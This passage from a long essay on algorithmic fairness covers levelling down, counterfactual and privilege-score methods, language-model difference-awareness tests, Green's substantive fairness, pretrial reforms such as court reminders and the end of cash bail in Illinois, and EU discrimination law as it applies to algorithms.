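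Even under the best rule in the table, group a falls further behind, because group b's average rises by 17.5 points. A policy can therefore help a disadvantaged group in absolute terms while widening inequality.

Liu and colleagues suggest that if the bank knows how loans affect people, it could directly maximise the disadvantaged group's average score, subject to a limit on lost profit. In this example, it would lend to the same 40 people as under equal opportunity. Their model assumes that the credit score contains all the relevant information about repayment and that being refused a loan does not, on average, change an applicant's score.

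### Levelling down

Parity rules can also lead developers to close a gap by making the better-served group worse off without helping the other group. Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell (2023) call this *levelling down* in *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning*.

Suppose a model detects 90% of cancers in one group and 70% in another, and developers can raise the second figure to 80% but no higher. To make the detection rates equal, they must lower the first figure to 80%. The model then misses ten more cases for every hundred people with cancer in the first group, and nobody in the second group benefits from that reduction. The equation for equal rates measures only the difference between the groups, so it does not distinguish between raising one rate and lowering the other.

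Mittelstadt and colleagues propose *minimum rate constraints* instead. Where TPR is the share of cancers the model detects, developers would replace

TPR_a = TPR_b

with

TPR_a ≥ m and TPR_b ≥ m

If the minimum detection rate m is 80%, the model can keep detecting 90% of cancers in the first group. Someone has to choose the minimum, and the second group still has a lower detection rate. This gap seems acceptable in cancer screening, because finding one person's cancer is valuable regardless of how many other cancers the model finds.

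University places are different because they are limited, so admitting one applicant means rejecting another. Mittelstadt and colleagues object to losses that aren't needed for anyone else to gain, so their objection doesn't rule out redistributing places. But a minimum admission rate for each group could leave a racial hierarchy in place, so minimum rates are better suited to fixing bad service than unequal status.

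### Predictions for a fairer world

Causal methods take a different approach and ask how group membership has affected the information about a person. Kusner, Loftus, Russell and Silva (2017) define *counterfactual fairness* as the requirement that a person's prediction would be the same if they had belonged to another group:

P(Ŷ_{A←a}(U) = y | X = x, A = a) = P(Ŷ_{A←a′}(U) = y | X = x, A = a)

U stands for background factors that group membership does not affect. The notation A←a′ means the modeller sets the person's group to a′ and recalculates everything the group influences.

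In the university example, suppose race affects test scores only through schooling and lowers every Black applicant's score by 100 points. A Black applicant who scores 650 is 150 points above the Black average of 500, so the modeller infers that U is 150. The modeller then changes the applicant's race and adds the same 150 points to the white average of 600, which gives 750. A counterfactually fair model must treat this applicant like a white applicant who scores 750. If the model admits applicants by U alone, it reproduces the rank-within-group rule, because the modeller has assumed that race, through schooling, explains the whole gap between the two averages.

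Bothmann, Boustani and colleagues (2025), in *Privilege Scores*, measure how far a person's prediction differs from the one they would have in a fair world:

δ = π(x) − ψ(x_F)

Here π(x) is the predicted chance of a good outcome given the person's actual features, and ψ(x_F) is the chance given the features they would have if the protected attribute had no effect on the outcome. A negative score indicates a disadvantage. Analysts have to draw a causal diagram, adjust the features and past outcomes that group membership has affected, and train a second model on the adjusted data.

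In a fictional example, a bank predicts that Amina has a 30% chance of repaying a mortgage, but in a world without gender discrimination the figure would be 97%. Her privilege score is the difference, −0.67. Her lack of a science or engineering degree accounts for −0.25 and her lack of a leadership role for −0.12. The remaining −0.30 comes from differences between the models used for the two predictions. The bank might defend the first two parts as legitimate effects of her career, but the remainder could point to discrimination.

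Bothmann and colleagues also analysed mortgage applications in Louisiana in 2022. Non-white applicants had an average privilege score of about −0.25 for getting a loan, and most of this did not come through the measured features. That part could reflect direct discrimination or missing information such as credit history, which the analysis did not include. In a second dataset, Black law students had an average privilege score of −0.149 for passing the bar exam, of which −0.111 came through the law school admission test. Bothmann and colleagues conclude that policymakers should try to equalise scores on that test. But if the test mainly measures earlier schooling, coaching students for it might do little to help them pass the bar exam.

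The results depend on the diagram. When Bothmann and colleagues deliberately omitted a causal link in a simulation, one estimation method's average squared error rose from 0.011 to 0.024. The other method was more robust, but its error also rose.

Even with a correct privilege score, the bank does not know what will happen if it lends to Amina now. With the gains and losses in the earlier lending example, a loan to someone with a 97% chance of repaying raises their credit score by an average of 45.5 points. A loan to someone with a 30% chance lowers it by an average of 55 points. If discrimination has reduced Amina's income, an ordinary mortgage may make things worse, and a grant or cheaper loan would be a better remedy.

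### What would it mean to change someone's race?

Counterfactual fairness requires us to say how a person would differ if they had another race. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann argue that there may be no clear answer, because some features are *constitutive* of a social category, meaning that they are part of what it is to belong to the category rather than effects of it. Bynum, Loftus and Stoyanovich (2021), in *Disaggregated Interventions to Reduce Inequality*, give race and socioeconomic history as a possible example.

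The university's modeller treated worse schooling as an effect of race. If a history of exclusion from good schools is instead part of what it means to be Black in the United States, the modeller can't change the applicant's race and then calculate the effect on schooling, so it is no longer clear that the applicant would have scored 750.

Bynum and colleagues, who include one of the developers of counterfactual fairness, propose a method that does not require imagining the same person with a different race or gender. They use these traits only to sort people into groups, then model the effect of something an institution can change. Suppose 5% of qualified women and 10% of qualified men apply to an employer, although both groups are equally interested. A stall at one careers fair would raise these figures to 7% and 12%, while a stall at another would raise the women's figure to 9% and leave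 the men's at 10%. An employer that wants to reduce the gap should choose the second fair. To make that choice, it only needs to know how women and men respond to each stall.

This is useful for policies that affect many people at once, if the institution can estimate their effects. It does not make predictions about individuals fair, so the employer cannot use it to decide whom to hire.

### Measuring social conditions

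Tang, London and colleagues (2026) make a related criticism of causal methods in *Beyond Sensitive Attributes, ML Fairness Should Quantify Structural Injustice via Social Determinants*. An arrow from race to education in a causal model often represents the effects of neighbourhoods and schools, but changing race in the model does not correspond to improving any school. They want researchers to measure *social determinants*, which are conditions shared by people in the same place or institution and shaped largely by social forces. School funding per pupil is a social determinant, but a postcode is not, because it is only a label and not a condition that anyone can improve.

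People of the same race and sex can live in very different conditions. Tang and colleagues report that the median income of Black women in California is $38,000 in the least deprived areas and $18,800 in the most deprived. This is weak evidence that places affect incomes, since people with more money can move to better areas and the deprivation index partly reflects income. Their health care data are more informative. In a Midwestern hospital system that used the same screening guidelines everywhere, white women in deprived areas had their first breast cancer screening on average more than three years later than white women in better-off areas.

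In a simulation, giving women in the deprived areas the earlier screening pattern raised early detections from 1,367 to 1,461 per 10,000 women screened. Tang and colleagues do not claim to show what causes the delay.

Racial quotas can fail to account for such differences, just as the university's separate cut-offs don't account for the quality of each applicant's school. Tang and colleagues study a similar problem in a model with a rich and a poor region, where only the region affects how well prepared applicants are. They prove that if the gap between the regions is small compared with the preference the quota gives, majority applicants from the poor region must meet a higher standard than minority applicants from the rich one. A fixed quota is therefore more likely to have this effect as the regions become more equal. The model leaves out racial discrimination within a region or school,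 and such discrimination would be a reason to keep considering race.

Tang and colleagues also suggest a metric, *Social Determinant Parity*, which compares outcomes across areas with different levels of deprivation. It applies demographic parity to areas instead of racial groups, so a bank that enforced it could repeat the harm in the lending example. They recommend auditing such disparities before trying to correct them.

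### Do language models recognise relevant differences?

People also ask language models questions about social groups, and the right answer sometimes depends on the group. Wang, Phan and colleagues (2025), in *Fairness through Difference Awareness*, reviewed 37 fairness tests for language models and found that 32 reward treating all groups the same. They created eight tests with 2,000 multiple-choice questions each. The correct answer picks out one group in half the questions and treats the groups alike in the other half.

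Some questions are factual, such as which religious group in a country has the stronger case for asylum in the United States. Others depend on a stated value. In one test, the question is whether there should be more effort to recruit Black or white Americans into a given occupation. The researchers count "Black Americans" as the correct answer if the job is well paid and Black workers are underrepresented in it.

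They use two scores:

DiffAware = correct choices of a group ÷ all questions that call for different treatment

CtxtAware = correct choices of a group ÷ (correct choices of a group + choices of any group where equal treatment is correct)

A model that always picked a group, and picked the right group whenever there was a right answer, would score 100% on DiffAware but only 50% on CtxtAware.

In late 2024, Wang and colleagues tested ten models. GPT-4o and Gemma-2 9b scored at least 95% on existing fairness tests but rarely above 75% on the new ones. The researchers then added common debiasing instructions, such as to avoid stereotypes, to the prompts of three larger models, which lowered DiffAware in nearly every case. The asylum questions were an exception, perhaps because the instructions made models less likely to deny asylum to both groups. Some models also gave wrong answers to factual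 questions they had previously answered correctly, for example that women were not overrepresented in an occupation. Prompts that encouraged models to consider group differences raised DiffAware on the value questions but generally lowered CtxtAware.

In *Do LLMs Really Lack Difference Awareness?*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) tried to solve this by having the model first decide whether group membership matters and then answer the question. The table shows results for GPT-5.6 Luna on the recruitment questions. The last column follows from the overall accuracy they report.

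| Prompt | Correct when groups should be treated differently | Correct when groups should be treated alike |
|---|---|---|
| Question alone | 77% | 44% |
| Debiasing (average of three prompts) | 25% | 91% |
| Two steps | 90% | 14% |
| Two steps, with the correct first answer supplied | 92% | 80% |

One of the three debiasing prompts only repeated the question, so the average does not isolate the effect of the instructions. The three prompts' DiffAware scores were 63%, 6% and 5%.

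The table only partly supports Zhang and colleagues' argument that models have difference awareness but default to equal treatment because it is simpler. In the first step, GPT-5.6 Luna decided that group membership mattered in 97% of the questions, although it mattered in only half. The two-step prompt mostly replaced one automatic answer with another, and overall accuracy fell from 60% to 52%. When the researchers supplied the correct answer to the first step, the model did well on both kinds of question, so its main difficulty on this test was deciding when a difference matters.

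"Correct" here also means agreeing with the researchers about affirmative action. Wang and colleagues accept that people with other values may prefer other tests.

### Can a formula express substantive equality?

Davis, Williams and Yang (2021) doubt that standard fairness methods can undo overlapping inequalities of race, gender and class. They propose *algorithmic reparation*, in which developers use algorithms to expose and repair such harms, and abandon a system when necessary. A privilege score might help identify people who are owed extra support. But reparation is a goal people pursue by building, changing or removing a model, and no single metric defines it.

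Green likewise opposes turning substantive equality into a formal model. He accepts that a formula could capture some of its insights but thinks the formula would keep many of the limits of formal fairness. A developer has to define the groups, outcomes and available decisions in advance. Green wants substantive equality to guide which reforms an institution considers, including whether it should use an algorithm at all.

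Modellers can reply that mathematics can describe more than the decision itself. Kasy and Abebe measure a decision's effect on inequality, and Liu and colleagues model what happens to borrowers after a lending decision. Bynum and colleagues make reducing a disparity the objective and apply their method to public school funding in New York City, where the decision is which schools get resources. Bothmann and colleagues add that researchers who write a formula have to state what they are trying to correct, which makes it easier for others to object.

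This is a good answer to the claim that formal methods can only rearrange decisions about individuals. It is a weaker answer to Green's concern about which reforms an institution considers. An analyst can use a funding model to find the schools where extra money would reduce a disparity most, but the model will not cover redrawing the school districts unless someone has included that option.

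## What should change around the model?

Green wants reformers to choose a reform before asking whether an algorithm would help, so that they aren't limited to the options in a model. His method, which he calls *substantive algorithmic fairness*, consists of questions about a decision and its surroundings.

### Green's three steps

The method begins when somebody suspects that a decision process is discriminatory or unequal. Reformers first ask whether the disparities in the data reflect a social hierarchy and whether the decisions make that hierarchy worse. If both answers are no, they can return to the usual fairness metrics. A hospital could use those metrics for a model that predicts breast cancer, for example, because women get the disease far more often than men for largely biological reasons, and a flag leads to a scan that may save the patient's life. The hospital only needs to check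 that the model works well for both sexes.

If either answer is yes, the metrics are not enough, and the second step is to look for ways to reduce the inequality itself. Green draws two kinds of reform from the work of Anderson, Minow and Fishkin. The *relational response* reduces the disparity before anyone makes a decision, so that a disadvantaged group no longer has more of the attribute that the institution penalises. The *structural response* reduces the harm an unfavourable decision does, or the number of such decisions.

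The earlier formula for the gap in flags under separation shows how these reforms differ from adjusting a model. If t and f are again the shares flagged among people with and without the outcome, and each flag costs a person c days in jail, then:

gap in average days in jail = gap in base rates × (t − f) × c

Developers can change only t and f. The relational response narrows the gap in base rates, and the structural response lowers c. The table starts with the earlier example, in which the base rates are 40% and 20%, t is 0.7, f is 0.2 and each flag means 30 days in jail.

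| Change | Average days per person, group a | Average days per person, group b | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 12 | 9 | 3 |
| Perfect prediction | 12 | 6 | 6 |
| Group a's base rate falls to 30% (relational) | 10.5 | 9 | 1.5 |
| Each flag means 15 days (structural) | 6 | 4.5 | 1.5 |
| Both reforms | 5.25 | 4.5 | 0.75 |

If the institution responds to a flag with something useful, c becomes a benefit, and the group with more flags receives more of it.

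Green describes this as an escape from the impossibility of fairness. Separation and sufficiency would be compatible if groups had equal base rates, and the conflict between them would matter less if being flagged did no harm. But a county that has only halved the gap in base rates still faces the conflict.

Many reforms could count as a relational or structural response. To choose among them, Green borrows a procedure from the sociologist Erik Olin Wright. Reformers list the changes they would like, ask which would weaken the hierarchy in practice, and then ask which could win enough political support.

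Green's process considers algorithms only in the third step, and he expects many to prove unnecessary or harmful. When one looks useful, he recommends testing how people respond to its advice before anyone relies on it. He reports that pretrial risk assessments have led to fewer releases than their supporters expected, largely because judges responded to the recommendations in punitive and racially biased ways.

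### The method applied to pretrial detention

For pretrial detention, Green answers yes to both questions in the first step, since he attributes the racial difference in risk to oppression and thinks jail makes it worse. His relational response is to improve the conditions that lead to crime. He cites research finding that access to education, welfare and affordable housing each reduces crime. He would also decriminalise conduct that legislators made illegal to subjugate minorities. Algorithms could support these reforms. Some already help people get welfare or housing, and several states use them to clear old criminal records faster.

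Less crime does not necessarily mean a smaller disparity, however. If a housing programme lowers the base rates from 40% and 20% to 35% and 15%, both groups are safer and fewer people go to jail, but the gap is still 20 points. To narrow it, the programme has to do more for the group with the higher rate.

Green's structural response is to detain fewer people, whatever their risk, and to make detention less damaging for those who remain in jail. He cites several places that stopped seeking detention for misdemeanours and non-violent felonies and saw no increase in reoffending. Courts could also offer high-risk defendants social and material support. A risk model might still be useful for deciding whom to help first when a county cannot support everyone.

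### Reminding people to come to court

Courts detain people partly because they might not return for their hearings. APPR's *Pretrial Research Highlights in 2025*, a digest of American research, describes a survey of people jailed for missing court in one county in Kentucky and one in Utah. Among those who gave a single reason, 32% had not known about the hearing, 28% had no transport and 19% had forgotten the date. People facing more serious charges were more likely to have stayed away on purpose.

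A court can address forgetfulness without predicting who will forget. *Behavioral nudges reduce failure to appear for court* (Fishbane, Ouss and Shah, 2020) tested a clearer summons form and text-message reminders for people accused of low-level offences in New York City. These changes reduced missed court dates by 13% to 21% and led to 30,000 fewer arrest warrants over three years. In laboratory experiments, members of the public saw missed court dates as more deliberate than criminal justice professionals did, and this belief made them less supportive of such measures.

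*Automated Reminders Reduce Incarceration for Missed Court Dates* (Chohlas-Wood, Coots and colleagues, 2023) reports a randomised trial with 5,709 clients of the public defender in Santa Clara County, California. Half received text messages seven days, three days and one day before each hearing. Judges issued warrants for 9.7% of this group at the first court date, compared with 12.1% of the others. Over the whole trial, 4.8% of the reminder group went to jail for missing court, compared with 6.2% of the others, a difference of 1.4 percentage points (95% confidence interval 0.2 to 2.5).

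At that rate, the office has to remind about 71 clients to keep one out of jail. Reminders cost roughly 60 cents per client per case, so avoiding one jailing costs about $43. Even at the pessimistic end of the confidence interval, it would cost about $300.

Other trials had mixed results. Chohlas-Wood and colleagues list five, by Chivers and Barnes, Lowenkamp and colleagues, Fishbane and colleagues, Emanuel and Ho, and Owens and Sloan. Depending on the trial, the outcome in the table is either a missed hearing or a warrant for missing one.

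| Trial | Participants | Rate without reminders | Change with reminders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chivers and Barnes | 946 | 22.5% | +1.8 points (not significant) |
| Lowenkamp and colleagues | 10,228 | 13% | −2 points (not significant) |
| Fishbane and colleagues | 20,234 | 37.9% | −9.9 points |
| Emanuel and Ho | 30,870 | 21% | −8.2 points |
| Owens and Sloan | 1,096 | 50% | −6 points (not significant) |
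| Chohlas-Wood and colleagues | 5,709 | 12.1% | −2.5 points |

The 26% reduction listed for New York is above the range in the published abstract. Several of the trials without a significant result were probably too small to detect a modest effect. But Emanuel and Ho, who ran the largest trial, found no significant effect on jail bookings even though far fewer people missed court. The evidence that reminders improve attendance is therefore much stronger than the evidence that they keep people out of jail.

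These results also don't show whether reminders reduce racial inequality. Suppose 30% of one group and 15% of another miss court, and reminders cut both rates by a fifth. The rates fall to 24% and 12%, so the gap narrows from 15 points to 12, but the first group still misses court twice as often. If that group has less access to cars and childcare, reminders may help it less, and a free ride to court would be a better remedy.

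### Illinois after cash bail

Illinois made a much larger change on 18 September 2023, when its Pretrial Fairness Act ended cash bail, under which defendants paid for their release. Prosecutors must now petition a judge to detain someone. For most charges, they cannot do so at a first appearance. Where they can, they must show by clear and convincing evidence that the defendant is dangerous or likely to flee and that no milder condition would be enough. The law is close to Green's structural response because it limits how often courts can respond to risk with jail.

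*Pretrial Detention and Supervision Under the PFA* (Olson, Stemen and colleagues, 2025) found that jail populations fell in the first year by 14% in Cook County, which includes Chicago, and in other urban counties, and by 25% in rural ones. By July 2025, the statewide jail population had risen considerably but was still below its earlier level. Cook County and a few other large counties had more people in jail awaiting trial than before the law.

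Olson, Griffin and Stemen, in *What's Driving Increases in the Cook County Jail Population?*, traced much of the local increase to prosecutors. In the law's first year, prosecutors asked for detention in about 30% of the cases where the law allowed it on grounds of public safety, and judges agreed about 60% of the time. By June 2025, the figures were 44% and 67%. The share of eligible cases that ended in detention therefore rose from about 18% to about 29%, although the number of eligible cases had hardly changed.

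These two changes account for 41% of the increase in jail admissions between the first halves of 2024 and 2025. Another 37% came from people whose charges did not initially permit detention. Most of them had probably missed a hearing or faced a new charge while on release, and the law lets judges jail people for either. Hearing reminders could prevent some of these admissions.

Olson and colleagues found that the number of people in jail or under pretrial supervision had also risen, by 17% as of July 2025, and that the number under supervision in rural counties had more than doubled. They attribute much of this to a new state office that offers supervision in counties that previously had none, rather than to the law itself. Supervision is usually less harmful than jail, but a reform that replaces unconditional release with supervision can increase the burden on defendants. A study in APPR's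 digest found that after Cook County's 2017 bail reform, judges imposed restrictive conditions more often, and being Black was one of the strongest predictors of electronic monitoring.

The warnings that people would stop coming to court have not come true. David Olson, one of the researchers, said in IPM Newsroom's *A year after end of cash bail* that the rate of missed hearings was about 17% before the law and 15% after it, a difference he did not consider meaningful. In April 2026, he said the rate had still not changed much, according to WGLT's *Statewide data shows McLean County detains defendants awaiting trial at higher rates* (2026).

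The law's effect on crime is less clear. *It's Been Three Years Since the Pretrial Fairness Act Went Into Effect* (Coalition to End Money Bond, 2026) points out that violent and property crime have both fallen. *Three things to know three years later* (Tabor and Kapoor, 2026), written for the group Illinois Policy, replies that new charges rose in Cook County while crime fell nationwide. Neither trend shows what would have happened under cash bail, and crime might have fallen further without the law, as *The PFA at One Year* (Griffin, 2024) noted. Better data on rearrests would help, but the two state agencies responsible for collecting and publishing them have not done so. The coalition reports that two organisations have sued to obtain them.

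The most direct evidence on racial inequality is discouraging. *Policymaking and Pretrial Fairness* (Sims, 2025) used daily records from several suburban and rural jails to look for a sudden change when the law took effect. The jails held fewer people, including fewer people of color, but the share of people of color did not change. If a jail goes from 60 Black and 40 white detainees to 45 and 30, the harm to both groups falls and the difference narrows from 20 people to 15, but Black people still make up 60% of detainees. Whether that counts as progress towards substantive equality depends on whether we measure the harm to a group or its relative position.

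Harris County, Texas, had more encouraging results after it changed its bail rules for misdemeanours in 2019. According to a Duke University report that APPR summarises, the share of misdemeanour defendants jailed before trial fell from more than 60% to about 10%, while the rate of repeat arrests stayed at around 23%. Police still arrested Black and Brown people disproportionately, but the county now jailed and released them at rates similar to those for white people. The report compares the county with its own past, so other changes over the period could have affected the results.

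In both places, officials reduced detention without predicting risk more accurately. But the Illinois law let prosecutors decide how often to seek detention, and in Cook County their decisions undid much of the early reduction.

### Predicting whom to help

Reminders cost so little that a court can send one to everybody. Outreach workers cost far more, so an agency may want to know who most needs their help. Rodolfa, Lamba and Ghani (2021) studied this problem in Johnson County, Kansas, using a model that predicts which people with mental health needs are likely to return to jail, so that the county can offer them services first. The more serious error here is missing someone who needs help. The researchers found that they could make the model identify people at risk equally well across racial groups with a negligible loss of accuracy.

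This is the kind of algorithm Green has in mind, because a high score leads to support. It also shows that formal metrics remain useful after a structural reform. But the study evaluated whom the model would select, not whether the services keep people out of jail, and an accurate list is useful only if they do. Wisconsin's schools had accurate warnings for almost a decade with no demonstrable gain in graduation.

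Even where help works, an agency may do better by offering it to a whole neighbourhood than to individuals chosen by prediction. Shirali, Abebe and Hardt modelled this choice for units such as neighbourhoods, schools or hospitals. According to *Privacy, Prediction, and Allocation* (2026), they found that choosing individuals by prediction does better than choosing units only when inequality between the units is low and the budget is high.

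In a simplified example, a city has two neighbourhoods with 1,000 residents each, and helping one person costs $100. For $10,000, the city can buy a system that identifies everyone in need without error. Without the system, it helps people at random in the needier neighbourhood.

| Share in need in each neighbourhood | Budget | People in need who get help without predictions | With perfect predictions |
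|---|---|---|---|
| 90% and 10% | $50,000 | 450 | 400 |
| 55% and 45% | $50,000 | 275 | 400 |
| 55% and 45% | $12,000 | 66 | 20 |

When need is concentrated in one neighbourhood, an address is already a good guide to who needs help, and the city should spend the $10,000 on help instead of the system. When need is spread evenly, the system is worth buying unless the budget is so small that little would be left for help. Prediction is therefore least useful in the segregated conditions that most concern critics of formal fairness. However, the neighbourhood rule gives nothing to the 100 people in need in the better-off neighbourhood in the first row.

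*The Value of Prediction in Identifying the Worst-Off* (2025) gives agencies a way to compare the two uses of money, called the *prediction-access ratio*:

PAR = marginal value of expanding access ÷ marginal value of better prediction

Suppose an agency wants to find the poorest tenth of a city's residents. Screening slightly more people would find another 200 of them, and a slightly better model would find another 100, so the ratio of the two gains is 2. If both improvements cost the same, the agency should screen more people. If the extra screening costs three times as much as the better model, the agency should improve the model. Improving the model can be by far the better choice. For the hospital software, a better label greatly improved the selection, and changing a label is much cheaper than hiring nurses.

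The timing of help also matters. A city that waits to see who falls behind on rent will predict evictions better, but the tenants at greatest risk may lose their homes before it acts. *The Hidden Cost of Waiting for Accurate Predictions* (2025) shows in a mathematical model that high inequality can make such a delay unjustifiable. In the same model, a large budget also favours acting early, because an agency that can help many people has less need to rank them precisely.

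### The case against predictive optimisation

In *Against Predictive Optimization*, Wang, Kapoor and colleagues (2023) use the term *predictive optimisation* for systems that use machine learning to predict an individual's future and base decisions about that person on the prediction. They argue that these systems share flaws that are hard to fix technically and that cancel out the promised accuracy, fairness and efficiency. For example, the recorded label may not measure what the institution cares about, the people in the training data may differ from those the system now makes decisions about, and a good prediction might not show which action would help. They think developers should have to show how a system avoids these flaws, and that everyone should treat the system as illegitimate until they do.

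This differs from Green's objection, which would apply even to a perfect predictor. Wang and colleagues argue that such systems fail "on their own terms", by the standards their developers use to promote them. Several cases support this argument, including the hospital software that predicted cost instead of illness and the Amsterdam model whose bias reversed in use.

Putting the burden of proof on developers is reasonable when a mistake can send somebody to jail. It is less clearly right as a general rule, because an agency that rejects a model usually keeps making predictions by other means. For example, nobody required Amsterdam's caseworkers to justify their own biased judgement first. If only the algorithm has to be justified, the agency can fall back on a less documented method without defending it. A fairer rule would hold both methods to the same standard and also require the agency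 to consider whether it needs to single people out at all.

### Who decides today's cases?

A defender of formal fairness could accept everything Green says about schools, housing and jail and still object that he has answered a different question. Better housing may reduce crime in ten years, but a judge has 20 defendants to see this afternoon. Illinois did not remove this problem, because for every petition a judge still has to decide whether the defendant is dangerous, which is a prediction even if no computer makes it.

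Green's point that reformers have other options is a good answer for a legislator, who can change the rules, but not for a judge, who cannot. His method sets an agenda for reform but does not include a rule for deciding individual cases. While the reforms are under way, a court benefits from knowing whether its risk scores mean the same thing for every group and who is harmed when the scores are wrong.

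The two questions are not entirely separate, because some reforms quickly change which cases reach the judge. A text message can prevent a missed hearing next week, and a prosecutor can stop seeking detention for minor charges tomorrow. The harm detention does also affects which of the remaining defendants a court should detain. If detention does harm d and would prevent a crime that does harm h, a court minimising total harm should detain a defendant only when the risk of the crime exceeds d/h. If the court counts a crime as five times as bad as a spell in jail, the threshold is 20%. If jail also causes defendants to lose their jobs and makes them more likely to offend later, d might be twice as large, and the threshold would rise to 40%.

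There is evidence that courts should count these effects. A study in APPR's digest compared people held for more than a week with people released within a day, and found that detention raised the odds of a missed hearing or an arrest by about 50%. The people held longer may have differed in ways the researchers could not measure, so the true effect could be smaller. A court can raise its threshold without waiting for better schools or housing, but it must still decide how to weigh a lost job against a possible crime.

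## What do equality laws require of algorithms?

A lender or employer's chosen fairness rule may violate equality law, or following it may not be a defence to a discrimination claim. Most legal systems require formal equality, meaning that they prohibit treating someone worse because of race or sex. They differ on whether neutral rules with unequal effects are lawful, and on how far an institution may go to correct those effects.

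The earlier university example also applies to hiring. Suppose an employer uses the same test and single cut-off, and so hires 23 of 1,000 Black applicants and 159 of 1,000 white applicants. The test predicts job performance equally well for both groups, and unequal schooling again explains the gap in scores.

### Indirect discrimination in the EU

EU law divides discrimination into two kinds. *Direct discrimination* means treating one person less favourably than another in a comparable situation because of a protected characteristic. It does not require a bad motive, and accurate statistics rarely excuse it. In *Test-Achats* (2011), the EU's Court of Justice ended insurers' use of sex to set prices, even where actuarial data supported the difference.

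The employer in the example treats equal scores equally, so the rejected Black applicants would have to claim *indirect discrimination*. This occurs when a neutral rule puts a protected group at a particular disadvantage, unless the rule pursues a legitimate aim by appropriate and necessary means. The Court introduced the idea in *Bilka-Kaufhaus* (1986), a case about a German department store that kept part-time workers out of its pension scheme. If far more women than men worked part-time, the store had to justify the exclusion on grounds unrelated to sex.

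In a claim, the applicants first present enough evidence for a judge to presume discrimination. They could point out that Black people make up 54% of those refused and 13% of those hired. The burden of proof then moves to the employer, which can dispute the disadvantage or justify the test. If another method would serve the same aim with less disadvantage, the employer must use it. If no such method exists, the employer might well win, even though unjust schools produced the gap.

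Protection also depends on the setting. At work, the EU's equality directives cover race, sex, religion, disability, age and sexual orientation. For goods and services, including loans, they cover only race and sex. They do not cover income or social class in either setting, so a poor white applicant from an underfunded school has no claim under them on those grounds.

### Does a fairness metric help in court?

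Wachter and colleagues argue that EU equality law aims at substantive equality. On their reading, legislators and judges created the concept of indirect discrimination because a ban on unequal treatment alone leaves the effects of past discrimination in place. They conclude that bias-preserving metrics, which a model always satisfies if it predicts the recorded labels perfectly, are legally risky.

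Suppose the employer replaces its test with a model that satisfies separation but still hires few Black applicants. If applicants challenge that disparity in court, the employer cannot rebut the claim by showing equal error rates, because those rates measure agreement with the labels. If unfair treatment at work has affected the labels, the employer must also defend using them. Wachter and colleagues suggest that using a metric like separation where people already know of an unjustified inequality effectively gives claimants evidence of discrimination.

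They accept bias-preserving metrics for diagnosing errors, for labels that record a known fact such as a biopsy result, and for disparities that somebody has already justified in law. In other cases, they do not call these metrics illegal, but they advise users to prepare a justification in advance. They concede that a disparity under a bias-transforming metric also needs justifying. The legal problem therefore comes from the disparity, whichever metric the employer chose. Their argument strongly supports the warning that certifying that a system satisfies separation is not a defence, but gives weaker support for treating the choice of separation as evidence of wrongdoing.

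Weerts, Xenidis and colleagues (2023) read the law more cautiously in *Algorithmic Unfairness through the Lens of EU Non-Discrimination Law*. They agree that the ban on indirect discrimination obliges decision-makers, to some extent, to take account of an unjust status quo. But they deny that any single metric or threshold can show compliance, because the Court judges each case in context and seldom relies on statistics.

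In *Seymour-Smith* (1999), 77.4% of men and 68.9% of women had worked long enough to claim compensation for unfair dismissal. The Court did not think the percentage of women was considerably smaller. In *Kalliri* (2017), by contrast, it found that a minimum height of 1.70 metres for police recruits disadvantaged far more women than men. Neither ruling sets a threshold that developers could use to decide whether a gap is too large.

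Some of the Court's advisers reason in terms of structural inequality. *YS v NK* (2020) concerned a cut to large pensions that affected more men than women. The Advocate General, who advises the Court, attributed this to men's higher pay and greater share of senior jobs. Because the cut did not worsen the existing inequality between the sexes, she thought it needed less justification. A purely numerical test would have treated the gap the same way whichever sex it disadvantaged. Weerts and colleagues take her reasoning as a guide to what courts should ask about algorithms, but note that the Court does not follow it consistently.

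They also expect judges to be receptive to accuracy as a justification. This is the biggest practical obstacle to the substantive reading, because most developers can produce an accuracy figure that few claimants can examine. The figure may be based on biased labels, or on test data that doesn't represent the people the model is now used on, but a claimant who cannot see the data will struggle to show either problem.

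The law does not always allow a company to justify discrimination by its algorithm. Weerts and colleagues discuss a recruitment tool that Amazon developed but, according to the company, never used. It marked down applications that mentioned a women's college or a women's chess team. If a court found such details inseparable from sex, as the Court of Justice found pregnancy to be in *Dekker* (1990), the discrimination would be direct, and the tool's accuracy would not justify it. In *Jyske Finans* (2017), however, the Court did not consider country of birth inseparable from ethnic origin. It is therefore uncertain which of a model's many proxies a court would treat as inseparable from a protected characteristic.

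### How far may a European institution correct a disparity?

EU law permits but does not require *positive action*, which means favouring a disadvantaged group to achieve equality in practice. The Court of Justice has been strict about quotas, and in *Kalanke* (1995) it rejected automatic preference for women. In *Marschall* (1997), it accepted a preference for women because the rule let an employer choose a man when reasons specific to him justified it. Weerts and colleagues apply these cases by analogy to separate thresholds for each group. The rank-within-group rule, with cut-offs of 633 and 733, looks closer to the automatic preference that the Court rejected.

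The employer cannot simply close the gap by taking a benefit away from the better-off group, either. In *Cresco* (2019), Austrian law gave members of certain churches a paid holiday on Good Friday. The Court held that until the legislature changed the law, the employer had to extend the holiday to other workers. The ruling gives legal support to the objection to levelling down, at least where the benefit can be extended. The employer in the example has only 182 jobs, so it may not be able to extend them in the same way.

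Changing a model to remove its own discriminatory effect may not count as positive action. In 2023, the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights considered the dating app Breeze, whose matching algorithm disadvantaged users with darker skin or a non-Dutch background. The Institute held that the company would not discriminate by taking measures to prevent this. On that view, a correction restores equal treatment and does not need the special permission that a quota needs.

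It is unsettled whether European law imposes a general duty to make such corrections. Wachter and colleagues cite several scholars who infer a limited duty from the ban on indirect discrimination, even for institutions that did not cause the inequality. They acknowledge that courts have imposed specific duties to act only in a few narrow areas, such as reasonable accommodation for disabled people.

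### Meta's job advertisements

The Dutch institute came close to recognising such a duty on 18 February 2025, in a ruling on how Facebook shows job advertisements. The campaign group Global Witness had placed real job advertisements in several countries, including the Netherlands and France, and left the choice of audience to Facebook's algorithm. According to MediaLaws' *Impact of Meta’s policy changes on gender-based discrimination in its advertising model*, men made up 90.9% of the audience for stereotypically male jobs such as mechanic, and women 78.6% of the audience for stereotypically female ones such as preschool teacher. These figures are not for the Netherlands alone.

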